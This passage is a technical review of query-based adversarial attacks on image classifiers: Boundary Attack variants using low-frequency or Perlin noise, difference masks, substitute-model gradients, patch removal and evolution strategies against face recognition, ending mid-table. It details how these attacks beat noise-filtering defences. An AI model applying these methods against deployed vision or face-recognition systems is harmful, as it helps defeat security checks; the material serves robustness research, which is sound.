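Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, guessed that image classifiers also respond mainly to low frequencies, and that random low-frequency noise would therefore cross the decision boundary more often. They changed only how the Boundary Attack draws its noise:

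1. Choose a ratio r between 0 and 1.
2. In each colour channel, draw a Gaussian random number for each of the lowest rd × rd coefficients and set all the others to zero.
3. Apply the inverse DCT to get a noise pattern in pixels.

The attack uses this pattern in place of the Gaussian noise. With r = 1/8 and a 224 × 224 photograph, it draws 28 × 28 random numbers in each of three channels, or 2,352 instead of 150,528.

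The walk still starts from an image of static, which contains every frequency. Guo and colleagues fixed the sideways step at 0.2 of the current distance. With that step, each pull back shrinks the remaining static by about 2% more than it shrinks the perturbation as a whole, so about 120 accepted steps should reduce the static's share of the perturbation to a tenth.

### Adversarial examples in the small space

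A smaller space is useful only if it contains adversarial examples. Guo and colleagues first added random noise of a fixed length to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often it changed a ResNet-50's label. The label changed most often around r = 1/8 and least often at r = 1, which is ordinary Gaussian noise.

They then ran Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attack while letting it change only the low frequencies.

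| Ratio r | Dimensions | Average MSE | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all frequencies) | 150,528 | 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 1.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ | 56.0% |

At r = 1/8, the attack still succeeds on every image, with a perturbation about 1.6 times as long. The typical change per pixel value rises from 1.3 to 2.1 brightness levels out of 255. At r = 1/32, the attack fails on almost half of the images because the space is too small. The average MSE there is slightly lower than at r = 1/16, probably because it covers only the images where the attack succeeds, which are easier.

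### Queries saved

Guo and colleagues ran both versions of the walk as untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 and counted a success when the MSE fell below 0.001, a typical change of 8 levels. The median number of queries was 4,020 for the original walk and 1,128 for the low-frequency walk. The original walk needed an average of 14,217 queries to reach an average L2 distance of 6.98, and the low-frequency walk needed 2,926.

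Only part of this saving comes from the smoother noise. The low-frequency version also makes one query per step instead of two, because it keeps the sideways step size fixed, while the original walk uses a second query to adjust it. The median number of steps falls from about 2,010 to about 1,128, less than a factor of two.

The best r varies from image to image. With a large r, the perturbation shrank quickly for about 2,500 steps and then stalled, whereas with a small r it shrank more slowly but did not stall. Guo and colleagues therefore chose r with Hyperband, starting several walks for each of r = 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 and dropping the worse half after every 500 steps until one ratio remained.

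The published query counts probably leave out the abandoned walks. Running two walks for each of four ratios for 500 steps takes 4,000 queries, more than the reported median of 1,128. Guo and colleagues also equate 30,000 queries with 30,000 steps, which would be wrong if parallel walks were counted. An attacker has to make these queries too, and they could use up most of the saving at the median. A fixed ratio avoids the extra queries. *GSBA^K* (2025), a score-based attack, draws its noise for every image from the lowest quarter of the frequencies on each side, or 9,408 dimensions.

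Low-frequency noise also helped a different kind of attack, natural evolution strategies (NES), which estimates gradients from a model's scores by averaging over random noise. With r = 1/2, the median number of queries for a targeted attack fell from 22,389 to 12,444.

### Perlin noise

Ken Perlin invented Perlin noise to give computer graphics natural-looking textures. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and colleagues, 2018) describes how to generate it. The program lays a square grid over the image and gives each grid point an arrow that points in a pseudo-random direction. For each pixel, it takes the four surrounding grid points and computes the dot product of each one's arrow with the offset from that point to the pixel. It then blends the four results with weights based on the curve 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³, where t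 is the pixel's position between two grid lines. The curve is flat at both ends, so no seams appear at the grid lines. A wide grid gives slow, cloud-like variation, and adding copies with half the spacing each time gives finer detail.

Brunner and colleagues draw a new pattern for each step by shuffling the table of 256 entries that assigns the arrows. They expect the results to look much like the DCT noise of Guo and colleagues. The main difference is that the DCT version removes all frequencies above a cutoff, while Perlin noise is mostly low-frequency.

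They first tested the patterns without a random walk, on the five defended models of the Adversarial Vision Challenge and 200 of its 64×64-pixel images, again with 1,000 queries per image. The attack adds random noise of a fixed length to the original image, and whenever the label changes, it shortens the noise by binary search. The median L2 distance was 11.15 with Gaussian noise and 4.28 with Perlin noise. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, these distances correspond to typical changes of about 26 and 10 levels out of 255. Random guessing works very poorly with Gaussian noise, but the Perlin version was good enough for the top ten of the untargeted contest.

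The gain was smaller in the Boundary Attack. In targeted attacks on the same models, Perlin noise lowered the median distance after 1,000 queries from 20.2 to 15.1. On an undefended Inception-v3 network, it raised the targeted success rate within 15,000 queries from 33% to 57%. Brunner and colleagues also combined it with two other sources of guidance.

Co and colleagues found that adding the same randomly chosen pattern to thousands of photographs fooled ImageNet classifiers on more than half of them on average. This is weaker evidence for smooth noise than it seems, because the pattern is Perlin noise passed through a sine function, which turns it into sharp bands.

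### Fewer dimensions or lower frequency

Low-frequency noise has fewer dimensions than Gaussian noise and, unlike Gaussian noise, is smooth. To separate the effects of these two differences, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, let a strong gradient-based attack change only some of the DCT coefficients. One version kept the n × n lowest frequencies, and the others kept the same number of high, middle or randomly chosen ones. With images 299 pixels wide and n = 128, each version kept about 18% of the coefficients.

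The experiments used 1,000 images to attack an undefended network, an adversarially trained one, and the four best defences from the NeurIPS 2017 competition. The low-frequency version beat the other three versions against every model, so having fewer dimensions does not by itself explain its advantage. It also beat the unrestricted attack in most tests on defended models, but did worse on the undefended network. Low frequencies did not help adversarial examples transfer between undefended networks.

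This last result seems to conflict with the random walks, which did improve on undefended networks. But a gradient-based attack already knows which way to go, so a restriction can only take good directions away from it. A random walk has to guess. The flat-boundary calculation for the Boundary Attack makes the difference precise. Let f be the share of the squared length of the boundary's normal that lies in the m lowest frequencies, out of n dimensions in all. While the image is still far from the original, drawing noise from those frequencies should divide the number of queries by about

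f · n / m.

If the normal is spread evenly over all frequencies, f equals m/n and the walk gains nothing, however small the space. At r = 1/8, m/n is 1/64, so the walk gains if the low frequencies hold more than 1.6% of the normal. The gradient test suggests they hold far more. On a flat boundary, restricting the attack multiplies the smallest possible MSE by 1/f, and the measured factor of 2.5 gives f = 0.4. The formula then predicts 26 times fewer queries. The measured savings are much smaller, so the formula correctly predicts a saving but overestimates its size.

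Several measurements show that f is large for photographs. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) used a version of DeepFool that searches only a small block of DCT frequencies at a time. For networks trained on ImageNet and MNIST, the boundary was close in low-frequency directions and far away in high-frequency ones. When they swapped the low and high frequencies in all the training images and trained new networks, the close directions moved to the high frequencies, although not in an exact mirror image. The effect therefore comes largely from the training data and not from the network's design alone.

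Liu and colleagues added noise to one frequency at a time in 1,000 ImageNet images. For a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and an adversarially trained network, the damage decreased unevenly from low to high frequencies. They also report that sensitivity follows the frequency content of ordinary photographs, which holds well for the transformer (correlations of 0.81 to 0.93) but not for brightness in the ResNet-50 (0.03). More convincingly, shaping a random starting direction by the image's own frequencies gave a median L2 distance to the ResNet-50's boundary of 26.1, against 46.7 for Gaussian noise.

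Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that ordinary networks are highly sensitive to noise in all but the lowest frequencies, which seems to conflict with the earlier result. On ImageNet, though, their map covers patterns with up to 31 waves across the image, while the r = 1/8 space covers up to about 14. Both findings can hold if networks tolerate the lowest frequencies, such as a general shift in brightness, but are sensitive to those just above them. That would also fit the poor result at r = 1/32, where only about three waves fit across the image.

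The DCT is not essential. Sharma and colleagues got similar results by blurring the perturbation or shrinking and enlarging it. *QEBA* reports that enlarging a small noise pattern works about as well as sampling low frequencies, and attributes the success of both to neighbouring pixels changing together.

### Defences that filter noise

Many defences clean the image before it reaches the classifier. Guo and colleagues tested two of them, JPEG compression at quality 75 and rounding each pixel value to 3 bits (eight levels). The original Boundary Attack made no progress against either. The low-frequency walk reduced the average MSE to about 0.001 within 30,000 queries, with no information about which defence was in use. A researcher who checked such a defence with the original walk would wrongly conclude that it worked.

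JPEG compression discards mainly high frequencies, because the low ones carry most of the picture. It therefore removes much of a Gaussian sideways step but leaves a smooth one largely intact. This explanation fits rounding less well, since rounding treats each pixel separately.

The competition defences that Sharma and colleagues studied failed in a similar way. Each put a cleaning step, such as a trained denoiser or a median filter, in front of an adversarially trained network. Against low-frequency perturbations, the winning defence was no better than the same network without its denoiser, and the defended models were roughly as vulnerable as undefended ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that adversarial training rarely produces low-frequency examples, so the network doesn't learn to resist them. In support of this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured that adversarial training moved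 the boundary away mostly in high-frequency directions.

Training a network against noise may even make it more vulnerable to noise at the lowest frequencies. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues added noise restricted to a narrow band around the lowest frequency, and the adversarially trained network made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one.

### Larger and more visible changes

The low-frequency space usually doesn't contain the closest adversarial example, so a walk that stays in it ends farther from the original. Guo and colleagues count queries only until the MSE falls to 0.001, and at that distance the restriction hardly matters. Someone who wants the smallest possible perturbation, for example to measure a model's robustness, should return to noise of all frequencies towards the end of the walk.

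Perturbations with the same L2 distance can also differ in how visible they are. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports that people are generally more sensitive to changes in low frequencies than in high ones. Sharma and colleagues could see their smooth patterns when each pixel value changed by up to 16 levels, but unrestricted perturbations at the same limit were invisible. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found low-frequency perturbations imperceptible on larger data sets, but its usual limit for those images was 4 levels. Using smooth noise to halve the L2 distance may therefore reduce the visibility of the change by less than half.

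### Dependence on photographs

CIFAR-10 is an exception to the low-frequency pattern. When Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with full access to it, their success rate fell from 54.6% with all 32 × 32 frequencies to 37.0% with the lowest 8 × 8. They attribute this to the small size of the images, which limits the range of frequencies. Maiya and colleagues attribute the exception to the data set itself. They found that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are most vulnerable at high frequencies and ImageNet networks at low to middle ones, and they repeated the ImageNet measurement on smaller copies of the images to separate the effect of image size from that of the data set. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that the frequencies a particular model relies on also matter.

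The swapped-frequency networks of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues are the extreme case, since an attacker would need high-frequency noise to exploit their nearest boundaries. Someone attacking a classifier of scans, spectrograms or other unusual images can't assume that smooth noise is the right choice, and if they see only labels, they have to use queries to find out.

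## Steering the samples with image differences and substitute models

An attacker who replaces static with smooth noise is using prior knowledge about photographs. Brunner and colleagues generalised this idea by treating the Boundary Attack as sampling from a probability distribution. The 2017 version gives every sideways direction the same probability. An attacker with reason to prefer certain directions can make them more likely without changing the rest of the algorithm.

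Brunner and colleagues call each such preference a bias. Besides Perlin noise, they tried a bias that uses the difference between the current image and the original, and another that uses the gradient of a substitute model.

### Noise where the images differ

In a targeted attack, the starting photograph and the original may already be nearly identical in some places, such as a shared patch of sky. Noise added there only creates a difference that the attack must later remove. Brunner and colleagues therefore concentrate the noise where the images still differ. The mask M is the absolute difference between the current image and the original, number by number, and the attack multiplies the noise η by it:

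M = |x_current − x_original|, η_masked = M ⊙ η / ‖M ⊙ η‖.

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. If three numbers differ from the original by 100, 10 and 0 levels, and their noise is 0.5, −1 and 2, the products are 50, −10 and 0. Rescaling the products to length 1 gives 0.98, −0.20 and 0. The attack recalculates the mask at every step, which requires no queries.

The flat-boundary formula for low-frequency noise also roughly predicts when a mask helps. Suppose the images differ in only a quarter of their numbers, and the mask confines the noise to that quarter. If those numbers hold a share f of the squared length of the boundary's normal, the mask divides the number of queries by about 4f, so it helps if f is above 25% and hurts if f is below. In a targeted attack f is probably well above 25%, because the features that make the model output "piano" must lie where the current image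 still differs from the original.

The mask also has a drawback. A pixel value that exactly matches the original gets no noise, so the attack can never change it again. This hardly matters when both images are ordinary photographs, but it would matter to an attacker who starts by pasting a small piano into the original image.

### Mixing in a substitute's gradient

Brunner and colleagues use a substitute model only to suggest a direction:

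1. Move the current image a small distance towards the original, so that the substitute probably no longer gives it the adversarial label.
2. Compute the substitute's gradient there, in the direction that makes the adversarial label more likely.
3. Remove the part of the gradient that points along the line to the original, which leaves a sideways direction g. Rescale g to length 1.
4. Mix g with the random noise η, also of length 1, using a weight w between 0 and 1:

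step direction = (1 − w) · η + w · g.

The attack is the ordinary random walk when the weight w is 0, and its sideways step is equivalent to one iteration of projected gradient descent (PGD) when w is 1. PGD is a standard gradient-based attack that takes many small steps and moves the image back within the permitted distance whenever a step takes it outside. Brunner and colleagues recommend a high weight when adversarial examples transfer well between the two models, and found that values up to 0.5 generally worked.

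Even a slightly accurate gradient is valuable. The photographs in their main experiment have 268,203 numbers each, so a random direction typically has a cosine of only 1/518, or 0.002, with the best sideways direction. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) An attacker can improve on this by testing many random directions and combining the answers. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, derive how accurate such an estimate is when it uses only the sign of each answer. After q queries, the average squared cosine is

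[2(q − 1)/π + 1] / n.

A gradient estimate from 200 queries, with n = 268,203, has a cosine of about 0.022 with the best direction. A substitute model whose gradient is equally well aligned therefore saves the attacker about 200 queries at each point where the attack would otherwise need an estimate.

### What a poor substitute does

A transfer attack relies entirely on the substitute model, so it can fail when the substitute's boundary is in the wrong place. Brunner and colleagues claim that their attack only slows down in that case, because its random noise still covers every direction.

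The flat-boundary calculation gives a rough estimate of the slowdown if the substitute's gradient is at right angles to the useful direction and the attack rescales the mixture to its usual step length. At w = 0.5, the random part makes up 71% of the step's length. The number of queries grows with the inverse square of this share, so it doubles. It rises by only 6% at w = 0.2, but by a factor of about 80 at w = 0.9.

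A gradient that points the wrong way does more damage than an irrelevant one. If its cosine with the useful direction is −0.01 and w = 0.5, the random part needs a draw about five standard deviations out to compensate, so almost no candidate survives. The claim that the attack merely slows down therefore holds for irrelevant gradients but not for misleading ones, unless the attacker notices the falling success rate and lowers w. Brunner and colleagues noted that some transferability must exist, since a high weight would otherwise reduce efficiency, but they did not consider this a serious problem because no known defence had eliminated transferability.

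### Testing each bias separately

Brunner and colleagues tested all eight combinations of the three biases in targeted attacks on an undefended Inception-v3 network. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target label, and allowed 15,000 queries per photograph. An attack succeeded if it brought the L2 distance below 25.89. The substitute was a pretrained Inception-ResNet-v2.

| Biases | Success within 5,000 queries | 10,000 | 15,000 | Median queries |
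|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 25% | 33% | over 15,000 |
| Substitute | 19% | 29% | 38% | over 15,000 |
| Mask | 22% | 35% | 44% | over 15,000 |
| Mask and substitute | 26% | 38% | 49% | over 15,000 |
| Perlin noise | 31% | 47% | 57% | 10,826 |
| Perlin noise and substitute | 32% | 50% | 60% | 10,277 |
| Perlin noise and mask | 46% | 72% | 80% | 5,485 |
| All three | 48% | 69% | 85% | 5,432 |

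Of the three biases, Perlin noise helps most when used alone. At 15,000 queries, the mask adds 11 percentage points to the plain attack and 23 points to the attack with Perlin noise, so the two work well together. The substitute adds 3 to 5 points in every pairing, but it barely changes the median when the other two biases are on, and at 10,000 queries the attack with all three does slightly worse than the one without the substitute.

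The substitute probably contributed little because it was weak. A PGD transfer attack with the same model succeeded on 7% of the photographs within 500 queries and on only 9% within 15,000. The random walk still gained something from this substitute.

All eight versions used the same starting images and step settings, so the comparison between rows is fair. But the images and settings differ from the 2017 defaults, so the first row is not a measurement of the 2017 attack. Brunner and colleagues used their own step-size schedule. For each starting image, they searched the ImageNet validation set for the picture of the target class closest to the original, then used a binary search, usually of fewer than ten queries, to reach the boundary.

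The choice of starting image also favours the mask, because the mask works best when the two photographs have similar backgrounds. An attacker with only one picture of the target class might gain much less. The experiment does not cover untargeted attacks that start from random noise, where the mask would at first have no meaningful regions to pick out.

The averages also hide some failures. For one photograph of a cello, with "black stork" as the target, the substitute alone made the final perturbation larger, while all three biases together made it 88% smaller.

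### The Adversarial Vision Challenge

The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge was a harder test for the biased attack, because the organisers ran it against other teams' defences and allowed only 1,000 queries per image. More than 60 teams took part, and the organisers scored each attack by its median L2 distance.

Brunner and colleagues took second place in the targeted track with Perlin noise and a substitute gradient at w = 0.5. They had no time to add the mask. Perlin noise alone had lowered the median distance from 20.2 to 15.1, and adding the substitute lowered it to 9.5. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a distance of 9.5 is a typical change of 22 brightness levels out of 255. A change that size is still visible, but in one example the butterfly from the starting photograph had almost disappeared, while the plain attack left it clearly recognisable.

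The substitute cut the distance by 37%, a much clearer gain than in the Inception-v3 experiment. Brunner and colleagues suggest that this was because the models were better matched. They used two public baseline networks, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, and the ResNet-50 had been adversarially trained, like most of the winning defences.

Most of the other successful attacks were PGD transfer attacks with much larger groups of carefully trained substitutes. Brunner and colleagues conclude that their method uses substitutes more efficiently than direct transfer does. Their ranking in the contest supports this, although other differences between the entries could also explain it.

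### Many directions from one substitute

The gradient in the biased attack gives one direction, which stays the same until the attack accepts a step. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, use a substitute model to produce a different direction at every step. They start from the observation that random pixel noise hardly changes a network's output, so most random steps give the attacker little information.

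Their method, output-diversified sampling (ODS), draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each of the substitute's labels. It adds up the substitute's scores with those weights and takes the gradient of the total with respect to the image:

v = ∇ₓ(w_d · f(x)) / ‖∇ₓ(w_d · f(x))‖.

Here f(x) is the list of scores before the softmax, and w_d is a list of random weights, unrelated to the mixing weight w. The direction v is the one in which the weighted sum of the scores increases fastest. Boundary-ODS is the Boundary Attack with v in place of Gaussian noise. If the attacker has several substitute models, it picks one at random for each step.

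Tashiro and colleagues first checked that directions computed on one network also produce varied outputs on another. When they applied directions from a VGG-19 to a ResNet-50, the outputs were on average 0.79 apart, against 0.07 for Gaussian noise of the same length. Directions from substitutes with random, untrained weights did not produce such variety.

The boundary's geometry explains much of why this works. Where the model is undecided between two labels, the boundary's normal is the gradient of the difference between their scores, which is one of the combinations that ODS can draw. If the substitute were identical to the target, the normal would therefore lie in a space of at most 1,000 dimensions for ImageNet, instead of 150,528. A real substitute captures only part of the normal, but a modest part is enough because the space is so small.

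Tashiro and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on 300 ImageNet images. Their main test used four pretrained substitutes: VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2. The table gives median L2 distances.

| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | 10,000 | Targeted, 1,000 queries | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 45.07 | 4.30 | 73.94 | 27.05 |
| HopSkipJump | 14.86 | 1.79 | 65.88 | 18.25 |
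| Boundary-ODS, four substitutes | 7.57 | 0.57 | 27.24 | 3.76 |
| Boundary-ODS, ResNet-34 only | 9.90 | 0.79 | 31.32 | 7.89 |
| Boundary-ODS, VGG-19 only | 22.68 | 1.52 | 49.18 | 17.75 |
| Boundary-ODS, five substitutes trained on other classes | 11.27 | 0.98 | 41.67 | 8.39 |
| Boundary-ODS, one substitute trained on other classes | 19.45 | 1.66 | 47.86 | 20.46 |

With four substitutes, the distance after 10,000 queries is about a seventh of the plain attack's in both kinds of test. In the targeted test, the typical change falls from about 18 brightness levels to 2.5. With VGG-19 as the only substitute, the targeted result is barely better than that of HopSkipJump, which needs no substitute. The large gain depends on having several substitutes, or one that resembles the target.

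The last two rows of the table cover the usual case, in which the attacker lacks the target's training data. Tashiro and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on 100 ImageNet classes that did not appear in the test. Using five of these networks still cut the targeted distance by more than two thirds, but using only one did worse than HopSkipJump. The result is encouraging for the attacker but limited, because the other classes also came from ImageNet and so consisted of similar photographs.

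Variety in the sampled directions matters as well as accuracy. When Tashiro and colleagues restricted the weights to +1 for one label, −1 for the original label and 0 for the rest, the attack did about as well as ODS at 1,000 queries, but by 10,000 it had stalled at 2.01 untargeted and 16.59 targeted.

Boundary-ODS also lacks a safeguard of Brunner and colleagues' biased attack, which keeps some random noise in every step. ODS replaces all of the noise, so the walk can move only in directions that the substitutes supply. Tashiro and colleagues showed that a bad substitute can make an attack less successful, using a score-based attack on an adversarially trained network. The attack succeeded on 89% of images without a substitute, 80% with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the substitute, and 98% with an adversarially trained one. Using both substitutes also gave 98%, so the good one made up for the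 bad one. Tashiro and colleagues suggest switching temporarily to random sampling when the attack gets stuck.

The paper that introduced Boundary-ODS did not compare it with the biased attack. Boundary-ODS improved on the plain walk by much more than the biased attack's substitute gradient did on Inception-v3, but it also used better substitute models.

### Removing noise one patch at a time

The mask assumes that the attack should concentrate its noise where the images differ. Shi, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal*, look instead for places where the difference is unnecessary. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and process them together. Shi and colleagues found that they could remove all the noise from many patches without restoring the correct label, while even a small reduction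 in others restored it. The Boundary Attack shrinks the noise everywhere at once, so the sensitive patches limit how much it can remove from the rest of the image.

Their method, Patch-wise Adversarial Removal (PAR), starts from an image with enough random noise to change the label:

1. Divide the image into patches 56 pixels wide.
2. Find the patch with the most remaining noise among those not yet marked as sensitive. Replace it with the original pixels and query the model.
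3. If the label is still wrong, keep the change. If not, put the noise back and mark the patch as sensitive.
4. When no patches are left to try, halve the width, clear the marks and start again. Stop after patches 7 pixels wide.

This took about 200 queries on a VGG-19 and 250 on a small vision transformer. PAR needs no substitute, and its output can serve as the starting image for another attack. The table gives median L2 distances on ImageNet photographs, apparently with a budget of 1,000 queries. The biased attack ran without a substitute.

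| Attack | ResNet-101 | ViT-S/16, a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy starting image | 58.60 | 96.25 |
| PAR alone | 9.19 | 15.10 |
| Boundary Attack | 16.25 | 21.52 |
| PAR, then Boundary Attack | 7.29 | 11.09 |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 9.00 | 13.86 |
| PAR, then Biased Boundary Attack | 4.89 | 8.83 |

PAR cuts the Boundary Attack's final distance by 48% on the transformer and by 55% on the ResNet, which does not process its input in patches. PAR therefore helps with short runs in general, and the argument about transformers explains only part of its success. A plain walk run after PAR puts noise back into the patches that PAR cleaned, while a walk with the difference mask would leave those patches unchanged.

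Shi and colleagues also found that HopSkipJump ended at a distance of 65.81 on the transformer, three times as far from the original as the Boundary Attack, although *HopSkipJumpAttack* reports the opposite ranking on a ResNet-50 at 1,000 queries. In their targeted test, the biased attack ended farther from the original than the plain one (67.73 against 52.58), which conflicts with the gains on Inception-v3. Shi and colleagues used larger steps than Brunner and colleagues, and this result may depend on such settings.

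### Substitutes in newer attacks

Brunner and colleagues set the weight w by hand and keep it fixed. Ma and colleagues criticise this because a fixed weight does not adjust when the substitute's gradient deviates from the true one. Their attack, Prior-OPT, is a ray search that uses the substitute's gradient to help decide how to turn the ray.

Before following a direction suggested by a substitute model, Prior-OPT turns slightly toward it and measures how the distance to the boundary changes. This change sets the direction's weight. A useless direction gets a weight near zero, and one that points the wrong way gets a negative weight, so the attack turns the opposite way. Each measurement takes several queries because it needs a binary search, but the attack makes only one measurement per substitute and one for its random directions combined.

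Xu and colleagues added the same kind of guidance to their ray search, ARS-OPT, and called the result PARS-OPT. They ran several guided attacks on an Inception-v4, all with an Inception-ResNet-v2 as the substitute. The table gives mean L2 distances over 1,000 images. SQBA, a 2024 attack, combines substitute gradients with HopSkipJump's estimate.

| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
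|---|---|---|---|
| Biased Boundary Attack | 28.44 | 14.19 | 22.63 |
| SQBA | 19.03 | 7.42 | not tested |
| Prior-OPT | 18.13 | 4.03 | 19.80 |
| PARS-OPT | 14.02 | 3.82 | 13.67 |
| ARS-OPT, no substitute | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 |

All the guided attacks are far ahead of ARS-OPT at 2,000 queries. By 10,000, the biased walk has fallen behind ARS-OPT, while Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT are still more than twice as good. The biased walk may fall behind partly because of its fixed weight, and partly because of its step-size schedule, which Brunner and colleagues designed for short runs. In long targeted attacks, even PARS-OPT ends slightly worse than the same search without a substitute model.

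Recent attacks that use substitute models have mostly moved away from the random walk. Yuan and colleagues (2026) list three such attacks, SQBA, Prior-OPT and a variant of Prior-OPT, and none of them uses a random walk. The recent attack most similar to the biased walk is the Customized Iteration and Sampling Attack (CISA) of 2023, which *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes as an extension of the Boundary Attack. CISA chooses its steps using an estimate of the distance to the nearby boundary, but according to Ma and colleagues it still sets the substitute's weight by hand.

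## Learning the sampling distribution from earlier queries

Smooth noise and substitute models bring in knowledge from outside the attack. An attack can also learn from its own queries. The Boundary Attack does not use the results of earlier queries when it samples its next direction, but several later attacks use them to update the noise distribution.

### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy searches by mutation and selection. In its simplest form, called (1+1) because one parent has one offspring, the program adds random noise to a copy of the current best solution and keeps the better of the two. It needs no derivatives, only a way to tell which of two candidates is better. The search that Akimoto and colleagues analysed works this way, and the Boundary Attack essentially does too.

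A plain strategy draws noise of the same typical size for every number in the solution. Covariance matrix adaptation adjusts the size and shape of the noise based on earlier steps. The covariance matrix C has one row and one column for each number. Its diagonal entries set how widely the noise in each number varies, and the other entries set how strongly the noise in one number is correlated with the noise in another. If successful steps keep pointing along a narrow valley, the matrix stretches the noise in that direction.

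For a 224-pixel photograph, the full matrix would have about 22.7 billion entries. Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026) explain in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* that one way around this is to treat the numbers as independent, updating only the diagonal and leaving the rest at zero. The strategy can then learn that a pixel matters, but not that two neighbouring pixels should change together.

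*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) builds a label-only attack from a (1+1) evolution strategy with a diagonal covariance matrix. An image's score is its L2 distance to the original if it meets the adversarial criterion and infinity if it doesn't, so an offspring replaces its parent only if it is adversarial and closer to the original.

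### One step of the evolutionary attack

The attack starts from the same kinds of image as the Boundary Attack. The face pictures in the main experiments are 112 pixels wide and high, so they have n = 37,632 numbers, but the attack draws its noise in a smaller space of m = 45 × 45 × 3 = 6,075 numbers. Let d be the current distance to the original. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a list z of m random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and covariance σ²C, where σ = 0.01 · d. At the start, every diagonal entry c_ii of C is 1.
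2. Choose k = m/20 of the numbers, about 304, with probabilities proportional to c_ii. Set all the others to 0.
3. Treat z as a small colour image and enlarge it to 112 × 112 by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the four nearest old ones.
4. Add a pull towards the original, equal to μ times the difference between the original and the current image.
5. Add the result to the current image and query the model.
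6. If the new image is adversarial and closer, make it the current image and update C. Otherwise discard it and leave C alone.

The update in step 6 uses a second list, the evolution path p, which starts at zero:

p ← (1 − c_c) · p + √(c_c(2 − c_c)) · z/σ,

c_ii ← (1 − c_cov) · c_ii + c_cov · p_i².

Dong and colleagues set c_c = 0.01 and c_cov = 0.001. The path is a fading sum of the successful steps, and each step loses half its weight after 69 more successes. If the successful steps raise a coordinate as often as they lower it, the changes largely cancel and its path entry stays small. If they keep moving it in the same direction, the entry grows in magnitude and its square raises c_ii. The attack then chooses that coordinate more often and draws larger noise for it.

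This learning is slow. If one query in five succeeds, 1,000 queries give 200 updates, and each variance still has 82% of its weight on the starting value of 1. After 10,000 queries, that share is 14%.

The strength of the pull, μ, plays the role of ε in the Boundary Attack and involves the same trade-off. Dong and colleagues adjust it with the one-fifth success rule, which Ingo Rechenberg described for evolution strategies in the 1970s:

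μ ← μ · exp(P − 1/5),

where P is the share of successes among several recent trials. At a 40% success rate, μ grows by 22%. If every trial fails, it shrinks by 18%. The Boundary Attack's 50% rule looks at the sideways part alone and needs an extra query to test it, whereas the one-fifth rule uses the answers the attack has already paid for. A target of 20% is also not far from the 12% that the flat-boundary calculation gave as the best acceptance rate.

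### Why the noise needs a pull

Without step 4, the noise would have to bring the image closer by luck. Theorem 1 of Dong and colleagues limits how often that can happen when the attack searches all n numbers. The probability that a step with mean zero improves the score is at most

4 · λ_max · d² / (σ² · λ_min² · n²),

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of C. For a diagonal matrix, these are just its largest and smallest entries.

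The argument is easiest to follow when C is the identity matrix. A step brings the image closer only if its component towards the original exceeds the step's squared length divided by 2d. In many dimensions, that squared length is almost exactly σ²n. The component towards the original has mean zero and standard deviation σ, so in a successful step it must be at least about σn/(2d) standard deviations above its mean. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity falls far from its mean, then gives the bound.

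For a face picture with σ = d/100, the step has to be 188 standard deviations out, and the bound is

4 · 100² / 37,632² ≈ 0.000028,

or at most about 3 successes in 100,000 tries. Even this is far too generous. Chebyshev's inequality has to hold for every distribution, but this component is Gaussian, and a Gaussian draw lands 188 standard deviations out with a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁷⁰⁰.

But the result depends heavily on the length of the step. With these values the noise is 1.94 · d long, almost twice the distance to the original, which explains why the step never lands closer. If the noise is only 0.01 · d long, the required component drops to 0.97 standard deviations. About one step in six then reduces the distance, and the theorem's bound rises above 1, so it rules out nothing.

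The program probably used the shorter noise. Dong and colleagues report runs that searched all 37,632 numbers, and with noise of length 1.94 · d no pull could have produced a closer image. They presumably rescaled the noise to 1% of the distance, as the Boundary Attack does. The pull still helps at that length, because without it, even the steps that land closer reduce the distance by only about 0.003% on average.

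### What each part adds

Dong and colleagues measured the parts separately by attacking three face-recognition models with 10,000 queries per image. In a dodging attack, two pictures of one person must fail to match, and in an impersonation attack, pictures of two people must match. The table gives the average MSE for dodging and then impersonation, in units of 10⁻⁵, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The attacks in the first four rows search over all 37,632 pixel values. The last row gives the complete attack's results from the main experiment on the same task.

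| Version | SphereFace | CosFace | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|
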